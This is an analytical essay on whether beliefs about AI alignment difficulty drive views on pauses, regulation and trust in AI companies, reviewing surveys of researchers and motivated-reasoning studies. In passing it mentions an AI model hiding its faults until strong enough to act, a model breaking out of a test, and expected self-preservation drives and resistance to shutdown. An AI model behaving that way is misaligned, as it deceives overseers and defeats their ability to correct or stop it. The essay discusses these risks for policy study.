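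The point about robots is reasonable, but it concerns when a system would act, and a system could wait until there were enough robots. Work done over the next three years will also determine what kind of systems exist afterward. If alignment research takes longer than that, a danger four years away can still be a reason to stop now. Decker's forecast is most useful to someone who thinks the remaining alignment work won't take long.

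He also thinks that AI companies will dismiss warnings as a ploy if the people issuing them would never accept AI on any terms, and that treating everyone who works at a company as a bad person encourages this. Like Bostrom, he warns that a pause meant to last until people are sure of alignment might never end. He uses an example from the philosopher W.V.O. Quine to show that people can manage without such certainty. A visitor who hears islanders say "gavagai" at the sight of a rabbit can never prove that the word means rabbit, but people still communicate well enough.

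The example weakens his case against a pause. If people can rely without proof on a translation that fits well, they could also lift a pause once the evidence for alignment was good enough. His argument therefore applies only to a pause that could be lifted only with certainty about alignment.

### Other beliefs that decide the policy

People with similar estimates of how hard alignment is disagree about several other things. Their beliefs about some of those things could influence both their estimates and the policies they prefer.

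One reason is that people disagree about whether an agreement is feasible. Alexander doubts that there will be one, and Amodei calls a pause infeasible. The AI Futures Project would rather pause to find out whether an agreement is possible, partly, Lifland writes, to signal seriousness to China. A forecast about China should not change an estimate of how difficult alignment is, but someone who expects a race may call alignment hopeless when they mean that it is hopeless in the time a race allows. Wishful thinking could instead lower the estimate, since someone who sees no way to stop has more reason to want alignment to be easy.

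The value of a lead is harder to separate from the difficulty of alignment. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic intends to build the most capable AI it can control, use its lead for alignment research, and then gamble on using superintelligence for a "pivotal act", a decisive step that removes the danger from other developers. CA23 accepts that this might be the best strategy if the risk of misalignment is negligible, but expects the company to have less than a month of lead when the time comes. As with Aschenbrenner's plan, a lead that short helps only if little alignment work remains.

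The same question separates Amodei from Lifland's group. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve its successors. The group estimates that applying this wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The group welcomes that delay but wants one lasting many years. Anthropic's experiment, a 14-day wait, would delay the same milestone by about two weeks if the company continued it.

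A person's estimate of how difficult alignment is should affect how much they value a lead, but both can also depend on how much alignment research they expect AI systems to do. Someone who expects AI systems to do most of it will think that a lot of work can be done in a month of lead and that the problem is easier to solve. If that expectation is wrong, they will have both overrated the lead and underrated the difficulty.

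Trust in companies explains much of the remaining disagreement. In September, Amodei published an essay calling for regulation and slower development, which Sam Altman and Elon Musk received favorably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf agreed that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should regulate itself. That question remains even if Amodei's concern is genuine, which Karpf was willing to grant. Grace sees distrust of the public among the people around her, some of whom treat it as "a kind of wild and crazy god". She thinks that involving the public is not very dangerous, and that regulating AI too much would do far less harm than regulating it too little.

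Trust can change how difficult people think alignment is, because it affects which evidence they accept. Many of the encouraging results about current models come from the companies that built them, so someone who distrusts those companies will discount the results and may remain pessimistic. Trust also affects how people think about risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

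P(doom), the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, depends on how developers behave, so it is easy to mistake confidence in a developer for a belief that alignment is easy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that Amodei has to believe good operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. This describes the belief the strategy requires, but it is weak evidence about how Amodei came to hold that belief.

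A moral rule against dangerous work can make the exact estimate almost irrelevant. An employee who refuses to help build anything with more than a 1% chance of killing everyone will resign whether the risk is 10% or 90%, so new research that cut the risk from 90% to 10% would not change the decision. The same research could matter greatly to Alexander, who weighs the consequences of leaving. The rule implies nothing about how hard alignment is, but a person who has publicly condemned an industry might find it awkward to lower an estimate afterward.

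Beliefs about timelines can legitimately affect both how hard someone thinks alignment is and which policy they support. Decker would save a pause for later because he thinks there is time. Buterin describes another school that thinks AI might be able to destroy the world in less than three years. To its members, continuing at full speed looks like a death cult. Decker also believes that progress cannot make sudden leaps. If he is right, alignment would be easier, because developers would get more than one critical try. His belief about takeoff speed can therefore shape his estimate of difficulty, his timeline and his policy.

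People may also want time for problems that alignment would not solve. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai thinks at least one risk other than an AI takeover will probably stay unacceptable without a pause of perhaps several decades. His examples include protecting the welfare of AI systems, which may require understanding consciousness, and preventing AI-powered manipulation, which may require answering unsolved questions about how philosophy works. Someone who shares this view could believe that alignment is easy and still want a longer pause than many pessimists do. By contrast, wolajacy accepts a moderate risk of extinction but opposes a pause because development might never restart.

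### If AI spreads slowly

All these arguments depend on the assumption that very capable AI would quickly have very large effects. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this assumption in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world gradually and under human control. They distinguish between new AI methods, the products people build from them, and organizations' adoption of those products. Adoption is slow because organizations have to change how they work, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign them around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades too.

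On this view, nobody needs to solve alignment in advance for every possible system. A company would have to show that its AI was reliable in less important work before anyone let it run a power grid, and people could limit its access, monitor it and shut it down when it failed. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative and want governments to build resilience, including better defenses against attacks and faster recovery from accidents. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few developers because that concentrates power and leaves everyone dependent on those developers' safeguards. They can therefore reject most of MIRI's program without a firm view of how hard it would be to align a superintelligence.

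Rapid progress in capability does not refute the argument that AI will spread slowly through the economy and reveal its faults in less important work first. Buterin notes that AI went from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, but hospitals and factories still take years to reorganize. The more serious objection is that AI companies use their own models before anyone else does. A model can speed up AI research, or break out of a test as OpenAI's did in July, before the rest of the economy adopts it. A system that behaves well until it is strong enough to act would also hide its faults in the less important work.

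Slow adoption can also be an argument for a pause. Reed argues in the Semafor column that current models could produce years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today. If so, a pause of a few years would delay fewer benefits than its opponents fear, because people would still be learning to use the AI they already had.

### How Herd and cousin_it changed their minds

Seth Herd and cousin_it, who had failed to agree on who should control obedient AI, tried the same method on another question. *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026) is about where people who want to reduce AI risk should put their money and effort. This time each convinced the other on many points, and their positions moved much closer together. They published only their final statements, on November 28, and these show where they ended up more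 clearly than which points each conceded.

Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026), a tongue-in-cheek summary by an AI model, outlines cousin_it's and Herd's positions on whether to work on alignment or on slowing AI. cousin_it argues that people undervalue activism to slow AI, because the companies move faster than society can respond, and would shift some money toward it. One of his examples is Ralph Nader, the American campaigner who helped make cars safer without working on car technology. Herd thinks the answer depends on the particular project, and provides simple models and a spreadsheet where readers can enter their own estimates. The conclusion is to work urgently on both.

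According to the same summary, the exchange treats it as a serious possibility that some alignment work does harm. If researchers remove the visible signs of misalignment but not the cause, there will be fewer alarming failures to make companies and governments cautious. But holding the work back so that failures can happen, and then trying to finish it at the last minute, would be very dangerous, because researchers couldn't see how much time they had left.

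The exchange also suggests a middle course on resignations. Ideally, fewer than 5% of the alignment researchers at AI companies and a larger share of the people who make models more capable would quit publicly. This would draw some of the attention that supporters of stopping unilaterally want, while keeping most of the people Alexander's Plan C depends on. If everyone who was worried left, only optimists would remain to judge whether the systems were safe.

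Agreement may have been easier here because the question was where the next dollar should go, and two people can both favor moving some money toward activism while disagreeing about how hard alignment is. Their earlier question left less room for compromise because the answer depended on what people do with absolute power. Herd's top priority now is to find out whether alignment results from today's models predict anything about superhuman ones, which he says people judge largely by "vibes".

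## What surveys show about the link

A survey could show whether beliefs about the difficulty of alignment are correlated with views on policy by asking the same people about both. Researchers could then compare, for example, support for a pause among those who think alignment is very hard and those who think it is easy. The question about difficulty would have to hold time and effort fixed, perhaps by asking how likely developers are to align a superhuman system after ten more years of research. A question about p(doom) would be a poor substitute, because someone who thinks alignment is hard may still give a low figure if they expect governments to impose a pause. Pauses, compute controls, open release and the choice of AI's values would each need a separate question.

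No published survey seems to do all of this, but four do part of it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compared AI experts' beliefs with their views on when people should build AGI (artificial general intelligence). *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) asked alignment researchers about both alignment and a pause. The other two surveys covered thousands of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports results from 2023, and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 2024.

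| Survey | Respondents | Closest question about difficulty | Closest question about policy | Did they compare the answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 111 AI experts | Can we always turn off AIs that behave badly? | When should we build AGI? | Yes |
| Berg and colleagues | About 125 alignment researchers | Is alignment research on track to solve alignment? | Do you support pausing or dramatically slowing AI? | No |
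| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 AI researchers | How hard is the alignment problem compared with other problems in AI? | What rate of progress would make you most optimistic? | Not in the main results |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 AI researchers | What one thing most worries you about AI? | Should AI be developed as quickly as possible? | Only through a question about whether AGI is inevitable |

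### Beliefs about control and the wish for AGI

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. Around two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They also said when people should build AGI: never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. Field defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

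The answers formed two clusters. Respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that warnings of catastrophe are overstated, and that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. They also wanted AGI sooner. Respondents who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation and control, and put more weight on safety research.

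Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, while those who wanted nobody ever to build it rated it 1.8. This gap is large, at about 1.2 times the standard deviation of all the answers. But the comparison leaves out everyone who chose "eventually, but not soon", and extreme groups can differ a lot even if the link across the whole sample is modest. Field's diagram of the clusters connects any two answers whose correlation is at least 0.25. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other (0.25² ≈ 0.06), and with 111 respondents the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.42.

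Part of the pattern could come from respondents' professions, because the safety researchers differed sharply from everyone else on some statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
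| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. Even so, profession is unlikely to explain the whole result. If the group who wanted AGI never built had contained only safety researchers and academics with typical views, about 69% of the group would have had to be safety researchers for it to average 1.8. Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", so they could have made up that much of the group only if very few people chose "never".

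The three groups largely agreed about self-preservation (the last row of the table), which is surprising because it is one of the main technical reasons to expect trouble from advanced AI. They disagreed much more about how serious the danger is and whether an off switch would deal with it.

Turning an AI off is also only loosely related to aligning it. Someone could think that alignment is nearly impossible but a shutdown would always work, or that alignment is easy but society will depend on AI too heavily to switch it off. The question about AGI is similarly indirect, because a person can want AGI never to be built and still oppose a government ban, or can want this because of unemployment.

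### Whether arguments change the answers

Field also gave each respondent one of four short readings at random. Three were warnings: a summary of the alignment problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an essay on dangerous technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and an excerpt from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article about AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant, and the readings had similar effects.

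Field suggests that people may defend their worldviews and find them hard to update. But the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If answers have a standard deviation of 1.2, comparing groups of that size would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after the reading is more sensitive. The reading also took less than five minutes, which makes it a weak test of whether arguments can persuade experts.

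Even if a text had significantly shifted people's beliefs about AI, the experiment could not have shown whether that shift changed what they wanted developers to do, because none of the nine statements was about when to build AGI.

A longer event did change some people's estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026, where Soares gave a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and Kestin, a physics lecturer, questioned him. Among the 89 people whose answers from before and after the event were matched, the average estimated probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%; 29 people raised their estimate and six lowered it. Of the 15 who knew little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimate. None of the ten self-described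 experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. These results are compatible with Field's, since all of Field's respondents were experts.

Kestin and Soares asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Their question therefore measures beliefs about difficulty better than an ordinary p(doom) question, because respondents could not lower their answer by predicting strict regulation. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority also rose, from 73% to 85%. But someone can strongly agree with that and still oppose every proposed restriction on AI. Kestin and Soares did not compare the two shifts person by person. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

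Survey results are also mixed on whether people who know the arguments are more concerned. Among Field's respondents, those more familiar with instrumental convergence (the idea that systems with very different goals would seek similar things, such as resources and their own survival) tended to agree less that risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Field infers that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with alignment research, but the correlation could also arise because worried people read more about alignment. At Harvard, people who knew the arguments well arrived with about the same estimates as newcomers. AI Impacts runs the survey that Grace and colleagues analyzed, and its *FAQ* reports that researchers who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as the whole group, 5%.

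### What alignment researchers want

Berg and colleagues surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024, recruiting almost all of them through posts on LessWrong. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Respondents generally disagreed that alignment research was on track to solve alignment, but Berg and colleagues published those answers only as a chart, without a percentage. They wrote that the two results naturally go together, but did not report how often the same person gave both answers.

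The totals cannot show whether the two views are linked. Suppose that 80 of 100 researchers think the field is not on track and 60 of the 100 support a pause. These figures fit three very different patterns.

| Possible link | Support among the 80 who say "not on track" | Support among the other 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60 (75%) | 0 (0%) |
| None | 48 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| Reversed | 40 (50%) | 20 (100%) |

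The reversed pattern is hard to believe, but a weak link is quite possible. Berg and colleagues released the anonymous data, so anyone could calculate the correlation.

Even a strong correlation would need careful interpretation, because being "on track" depends on timelines and effort as well as difficulty. Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years. They were also more optimistic about significant progress on alignment before AGI than they expected their colleagues to be. Many who supported a pause may therefore have thought alignment could be solved with enough time.

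Although they supported slowing AI, most respondents disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might make AI more capable. Berg and colleagues suggest that these respondents thought AI was advancing so quickly that their own work would add little to its progress.

Berg and colleagues tested whether personality and moral values could predict who supported a pause. The most useful predictor was how much a person valued liberty, including freedom from government control. But the method measures only how much a score helps with prediction, so it does not show whether people who value liberty are more or less likely to support a pause. The test also included only personality and values, so it cannot show whether valuing liberty matters more than beliefs about alignment. The sample was politically narrow, with about 55% identifying as progressive and only four people as conservative.

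The researchers also misjudged one another's views. For example, they expected most of their colleagues to predict AGI within five years, but most did not. This is a reason to be cautious about claims based on personal impressions, such as Martin's observation that people who fear China tend to think alignment is manageable.

In 2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), which wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, ran two rounds of polls on more recent disputes. The first round, *Community polls on alignment controversies*, included technical statements, such as that robust alignment requires intervention during pretraining. *What is the alignment community thinking* reports on the second round, in which a panel of 14 researchers and a wider online community voted on similar statements. The community cast 1,444 votes on 15 statements, or about 96 on each.

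The statement closest to alignment difficulty was that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behavior from interpretability tools, as they can at level 7 on Martin's scale. In the community, 84% agreed, while the panel was almost evenly divided, averaging 0.4 on a scale from −5 to 5. This does not show that experts in general are less worried, because CaML accepted that its panel was unusual. By one commenter's count, about five of the 14 panelists worked mainly on animal welfare or AI sentience.

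These polls cannot be used to find a link with views on governance, because none of the 15 statements CaML put to voters concerned pauses, compute controls, open release or any other rule for developers. The wording also caused problems. One person told CaML that their answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how CaML defined the terms.

### Larger samples of AI researchers

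Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Of those asked about Russell's version of the alignment problem, in which an advanced system carries out a request literally instead of doing what people meant, 57% called it harder or much harder than other problems in AI. When asked which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, 35% chose slower, 27% chose the current speed and 39% chose faster.

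Grace and colleagues gave most questions to random subsets of respondents, so they cannot compare everyone's answers about the difficulty of alignment with their answers about the pace of AI progress. If each question had gone independently to a quarter of the sample, only about 174 people would have answered both. Because the subsets were random, the overall percentages still limit how strong the link can be. If 57% of researchers think alignment is harder than other problems and 35% want slower progress, then at least 22% of researchers hold the first view but not the second. Apart from sampling error, this means that at least 39% of those who think alignment is harder do not want slower progress.

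This result is among the most informative available, and it covers a far larger group than alignment specialists. It counts against the claim that thinking alignment is hard almost always leads people to want slower AI. However, someone can think alignment is harder than most problems in AI without thinking it is hard enough to threaten anyone's survival. For the question about speed, respondents were also told to assume that any change would affect all projects equally. Their opposition to slower progress therefore cannot come from a fear that careless rivals would catch up, one of the main practical objections to a pause.

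Many of these researchers may have thought a hard problem called for more work rather than a slowdown. In the same survey, 70% thought society should prioritize AI safety research more, twice the share who preferred slower AI progress.

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked 4,260 researchers to name their biggest worry about AI. About 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use. Researchers who named other worries may still have thought alignment was hard, since a person could see a 10% chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

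In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, the 51% who agreed that AGI is inevitable were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5% against 1%). But they were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

Only 5% named existential risk or alignment, so this does not show that worried individuals want to hurry. The two groups may be different people who share a belief in AGI. But the result shows how one belief can be related to views on both risk and policy in ways that a scale from optimism to pessimism misses. Someone who expects AGI whatever anyone does may take its dangers more seriously and also see less point in restraint.

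O'Donovan and colleagues also found that most researchers wanted advanced models to be open source, but did not define "open source". They did not report whether this view varied with beliefs about alignment, so the finding provides little evidence of how beliefs about its difficulty relate to support for open release.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities of extinction, as AI Impacts did, treats them as forecasters and hides their uncertainty. AI Impacts replies that O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for its survey, which was helped by payments and an invitation that did not mention risk. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. They used 4,260 responses from 99,516 invitations, about 4%. A low response rate matters most if people's opinions affect whether they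 take part, and AI Impacts tried harder to prevent this.

Both samples are now fairly old. A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues is older still and mainly of historical interest. Its 524 participants gave a median chance of 2% to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, as Grace and colleagues report. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025, when it described its methods.

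Newer panels ask about more recent AI, but not about the link. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years under business as usual. Catastrophic outcomes included financial losses above $100 billion, so these results are not estimates of extinction risk. The experts thought the developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern it had the most responsibility for dealing with the risks, but this doesn't specify what governing bodies should do.

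The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public how likely AI is to kill more than 10% of the world's population. It also asked when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. People can expect restrictions without wanting them, so MIRI and a developer that opposes all regulation could give the same date.

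### People missing from the samples

Surveys of people who work on AI safety often leave out those with the strongest views. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* complained that the sample missed people associated with MIRI and with PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause. *Big Picture AI Safety* summarizes interviews with 17 safety experts in 2023 and early 2024, none of whom worked at MIRI. The interviewer approached some MIRI staff, but none were available. Some interviewees thought the safety movement was wrong to campaign for a pause, while others thought it was wrong to support the leading AI companies.

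A survey that misses the most pessimistic people can make a real link look weak. Suppose that, among everyone concerned with AI safety, estimates of alignment's difficulty have a correlation of 0.5 with support for a pause. If a survey reaches only a middle group whose estimates vary half as much, the correlation in that group would be about 0.28, assuming the relationship is otherwise the same. Optimists who see no danger may also be missing, since they rarely join the safety community.

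Combining very different groups can have the opposite effect. Field added participants in a safety fellowship to a sample of mostly conference authors. Because of who joins such fellowships, the two groups could differ in both their beliefs and the policies they support, even if the two were unrelated within each group. A survey of the whole field would need enough people from each group to examine them separately.

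### The size and direction of the link

The published results support a link between doubting that people can control AI and wanting it developed more slowly, but the strength of that link is uncertain. It is large between the extremes of one small sample and may be modest across individuals. Even with this link, many AI researchers may think alignment is unusually hard but not want slower progress. The surveys do not measure the link for compute controls, open release or the choice of AI's values.

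A correlation in a single survey could arise because beliefs about difficulty affect policy positions, because policy positions affect those beliefs, because a common cause affects both, or because of selection. A common cause alone can produce a fairly large correlation. If timelines had a correlation of 0.6 with both beliefs about difficulty and support for a pause, and the two were not otherwise connected, their correlation with each other would still be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If a survey found 0.40 instead, adjusting for timelines would reduce it to about 0.06.

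Beliefs about timelines could plausibly influence both views on alignment and positions on governance. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and this answer was highly correlated with other beliefs about AI. Berg and colleagues asked about alignment and a pause, and also about liberty and AGI within five years, so their data would allow a first test for a common cause.

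Even if the link remained among people with similar timelines and attitudes to government, it would still be unclear whether beliefs about alignment difficulty influence policy positions or the reverse. Surveying the same people over several years could show which answer tends to change first. The Forecasting Research Institute already surveys its forecasters repeatedly, but it would have to ask them which policies they want as well as which they expect.

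## How jobs, allegiances and dislike of a policy can shape estimates

People who dislike a policy may come to doubt the problem the policy addresses. If this happens with AI, part of the link between beliefs about alignment and views on governance exists because the views shape the beliefs. Psychologists call the general tendency motivated reasoning, which means reaching a conclusion partly because one wants it to be true. The most relevant experiments are about climate change and crime rather than AI.

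### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tried to explain why US Republicans are more skeptical of climate science than Democrats are. They suspected that Republicans doubted the problem because they disliked the usual remedies, such as taxes and regulation. They called this effect solution aversion.

Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes an experiment in which Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures will rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, then evaluated a proposed remedy. One version emphasized a carbon tax or other government regulation, and another emphasized the free market, including new green technology. The forecast was the same in both versions, but only 22% of Republicans accepted that temperatures would rise at least that much when the remedy was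 regulation, compared with 55% when it was the free market. The remedy made no difference among Democrats.

Liberals reacted similarly to a remedy they disliked. In an experiment on violent home break-ins, the proposed remedy was either looser or tighter gun laws. When the remedy was looser laws, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen.

The experiments were small, with between 120 and 188 participants each. If 30 Republicans had considered each climate remedy, for example, the true gap could be anywhere from about 10 to 56 percentage points. Participants may also have been distrusting the source rather than believing what suited them. A forecast that comes with a carbon tax may sound as if a political opponent wrote it, and people have some reason to be wary of their opponents' claims.

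*Solution spillover* (Kafka, Campbell and Kay, 2025) reports four later experiments using issues on which conservatives and liberals did not differ at first. The two sides divided once the researchers paired an issue with a conservative or liberal remedy. People played down an issue if they disliked the remedy and exaggerated it if they liked the remedy. The researchers call the second effect solution attraction. The results support the original finding but are not an independent replication, because Campbell and Kay worked on both papers. The later experiments also measured how important or worrying people found an issue, and a temperature forecast is closer than those ratings to an estimate of alignment difficulty.

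In *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024) found no evidence that motivated reasoning explains climate change denial. Their preregistered experiment with 4,000 US adults tested whether people deny the problem to excuse their own behavior, so the result does not directly contradict Campbell and Kay.

A strict remedy can also make a problem look more serious. In *Exploring the counteractive effects of mandating diversity training*, Jin, Fitzsimons and Kay (2025) note that compulsory training can signal that discrimination matters, even though some people react badly to compulsion. A proposal to ban superintelligence might similarly persuade some people that the danger is real while making others doubt it.

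### Applying solution aversion to AI

No published experiment seems to have tested solution aversion on AI, so applying it to alignment is an inference. If the effect exists there, it is probably strongest where the evidence leaves most room for judgment. For example, nobody knows how likely today's good audit results would be if alignment were very hard. Someone who dislikes state control has a motive to think such results would be unlikely in that case, and so to treat the audits as strong evidence that alignment is easy. Someone who dislikes AI companies, and would welcome strict rules for them, has a motive to think that dangerous systems would pass the same audits. This judgment can change an estimate a great deal, even if neither person misreads a result or is aware of the motive.

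Nora Belrose's views fit this pattern. She fears that a successful effort to stop AI could lead to tyranny, and she thinks alignment is very unlikely to fail catastrophically. Anyone with that fear has a motive to believe alignment is easy. But she may have reached the two judgments separately, and the quality of her technical arguments doesn't depend on what led her to them.

Dislike of AI companies does not always go with pessimism about alignment. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors want strict rules for the companies but dismiss warnings about superintelligence as hype. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that large AI companies flood the public with warnings about possible future risks, whereas cigarette companies responded to evidence that smoking was harmful by asking for more research. A critic who believes this may discount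 high estimates of risk because the companies benefit from them. Distrust of the companies could therefore raise or lower someone's estimate of the risk.

The campaign group PauseAI argues that some people are not worried because the idea of extinction conflicts with comfortable beliefs, such as that technology is easy to control and that smart people are in charge. To protect these beliefs, it says, people may decide that the scientists who warn them work for big technology companies, belong to a cult or want attention. This may be true of some people, but campaigners can have motives too. Someone who has spent years calling for a pause might find it uncomfortable to learn that alignment is easy.

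Existing surveys cannot determine whether fear of uncontrollable AI leads people to want stricter rules or wanting stricter rules increases the fear. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) estimates that people who think current rules are not strict enough have a 59.8% chance of being strongly concerned about uncontrollable AI, compared with 28.7% for those who find the rules appropriate. A general anxiety about AI could also cause both the fear and the wish for stricter rules, since people who strongly believe that AI spreads misinformation have a 55.8% chance of fearing that it is uncontrollable.

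Researchers often assume one direction of causation when they analyze survey data. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to test whether trust and perceived risk predict support for slowing AI and banning some advanced kinds of AI. The model treats policy views as the outcome, so its results cannot show whether those views also affect perceived risk.

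A better test would be to give AI experts the same summary of the technical evidence, by the same named author, and vary only the proposed remedy. If solution aversion affects them, experts who distrust governments should rate alignment as easier when the remedy is a state licensing authority than when it is a prize fund for private researchers. Experts who distrust AI companies should rate it as easier when the remedy is to protect the leading company from competition. The experiment would need many more people than Field's, in which short readings had no significant effect on experts' beliefs.

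### Who becomes an expert on alignment

People's jobs can be related to their estimates of how hard alignment is even without motivated reasoning, because beliefs can also influence which jobs people choose. People who think alignment is hard but solvable have the most reason to work on it, while those who think it is hopeless may prefer to campaign for a ban.

In an online exchange, Seth Herd wrote that estimates of doom above 90% contradict almost everyone else who thinks seriously about the subject. A commenter replied that people with such estimates rarely become or remain alignment researchers, because they expect the research to be futile or harmful. A survey of current researchers would miss someone the commenter recalled, who had worked in AI in the 1990s, realized it was dangerous and changed careers.

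Herd agreed that this was a problem and explained how it could bias expert opinion. Suppose two people think about alignment for the same moderate amount of time. One concludes that it is extremely difficult and drops the subject for other work. The other thinks it looks fairly feasible, takes a job in the field and studies it for years. Only the second becomes an expert, although the first may have had a valid insight. That first impression and a wish to stay in the field may also bias the expert's later conclusions. Herd therefore thought people should probably adjust their estimates of difficulty upward.

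The bias could be large. Suppose that 100 people consider the alignment problem, and half think it is solvable while half think it is hopeless. If 40% of the first group and 10% of the second become alignment researchers, the field will consist of 20 optimists and five pessimists. A survey would then find that 80% of the experts think alignment is solvable, even though nobody changed their mind.

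Correcting for this would require knowing how likely each kind of person was to enter the field, which nobody seems to have measured. It would also be wrong to give everyone's first impression the same weight as an expert's conclusion. Herd drew a comparison with someone who avoids engineering because bridges seem dangerous and therefore knows little about bridge safety.

People who see no danger also have little reason to study alignment. The field may therefore lack both extremes, which would explain why its members can look like pessimists or optimists depending on whom they are compared with. In Field's survey, the few safety researchers were much more worried than other AI researchers, but they could still be more hopeful than the whole group of people who have considered working on alignment.

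Campaigns for a ban probably attract pessimists instead, since few people who expect alignment to go well would join one. Herd found it hard to name anyone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible and has visibly tried to make the best case that it will not be so hard. He considered this understandable, because MIRI and others spend much of their effort correcting people who are too optimistic. He wanted supporters of a pause to study the case for optimism as carefully as alignment researchers should study the case for pessimism. After trying to weigh both sides himself, he concluded that nobody yet knows how hard alignment is.

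Once people have joined a group, they probably hear its arguments more often than the other side's. A company researcher may hear mostly about improvements to audits, while a campaigner hears mostly about what audits could miss. Their views could then move further apart without pressure from an employer or arguments made in bad faith. To separate this effect from selection, researchers would have to ask people for their estimates before they joined and again a few years later.

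### Company staff who state high risks

Evan Hubinger does not fit the simplest version of the self-interest account, in which employees of AI companies play down the danger. He has stayed at Anthropic despite his high estimate of the risk, and *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he publicly called Jacob Coxon's warning correct.

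Hubinger's case shows that working for an AI company does not always stop people from saying the risk is high, but their jobs could influence them in other ways. An employee who admits the risk is high can still feel justified in staying if they believe their work reduces it. Hubinger's view that Anthropic is trying its best would support such a belief, and it is a convenient view for an employee to hold, though it may also be correct.

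An alignment researcher may even have an interest in a fairly high estimate. Companies would need few alignment researchers if the problem were trivial and would have little reason to pay any if it were hopeless, so self-interest would favor the belief that it is hard but solvable. People who already hold that belief are also the most likely to enter the field, so it would be common among researchers even without self-interest. Researchers might also believe it because it is true, and Hubinger's estimate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

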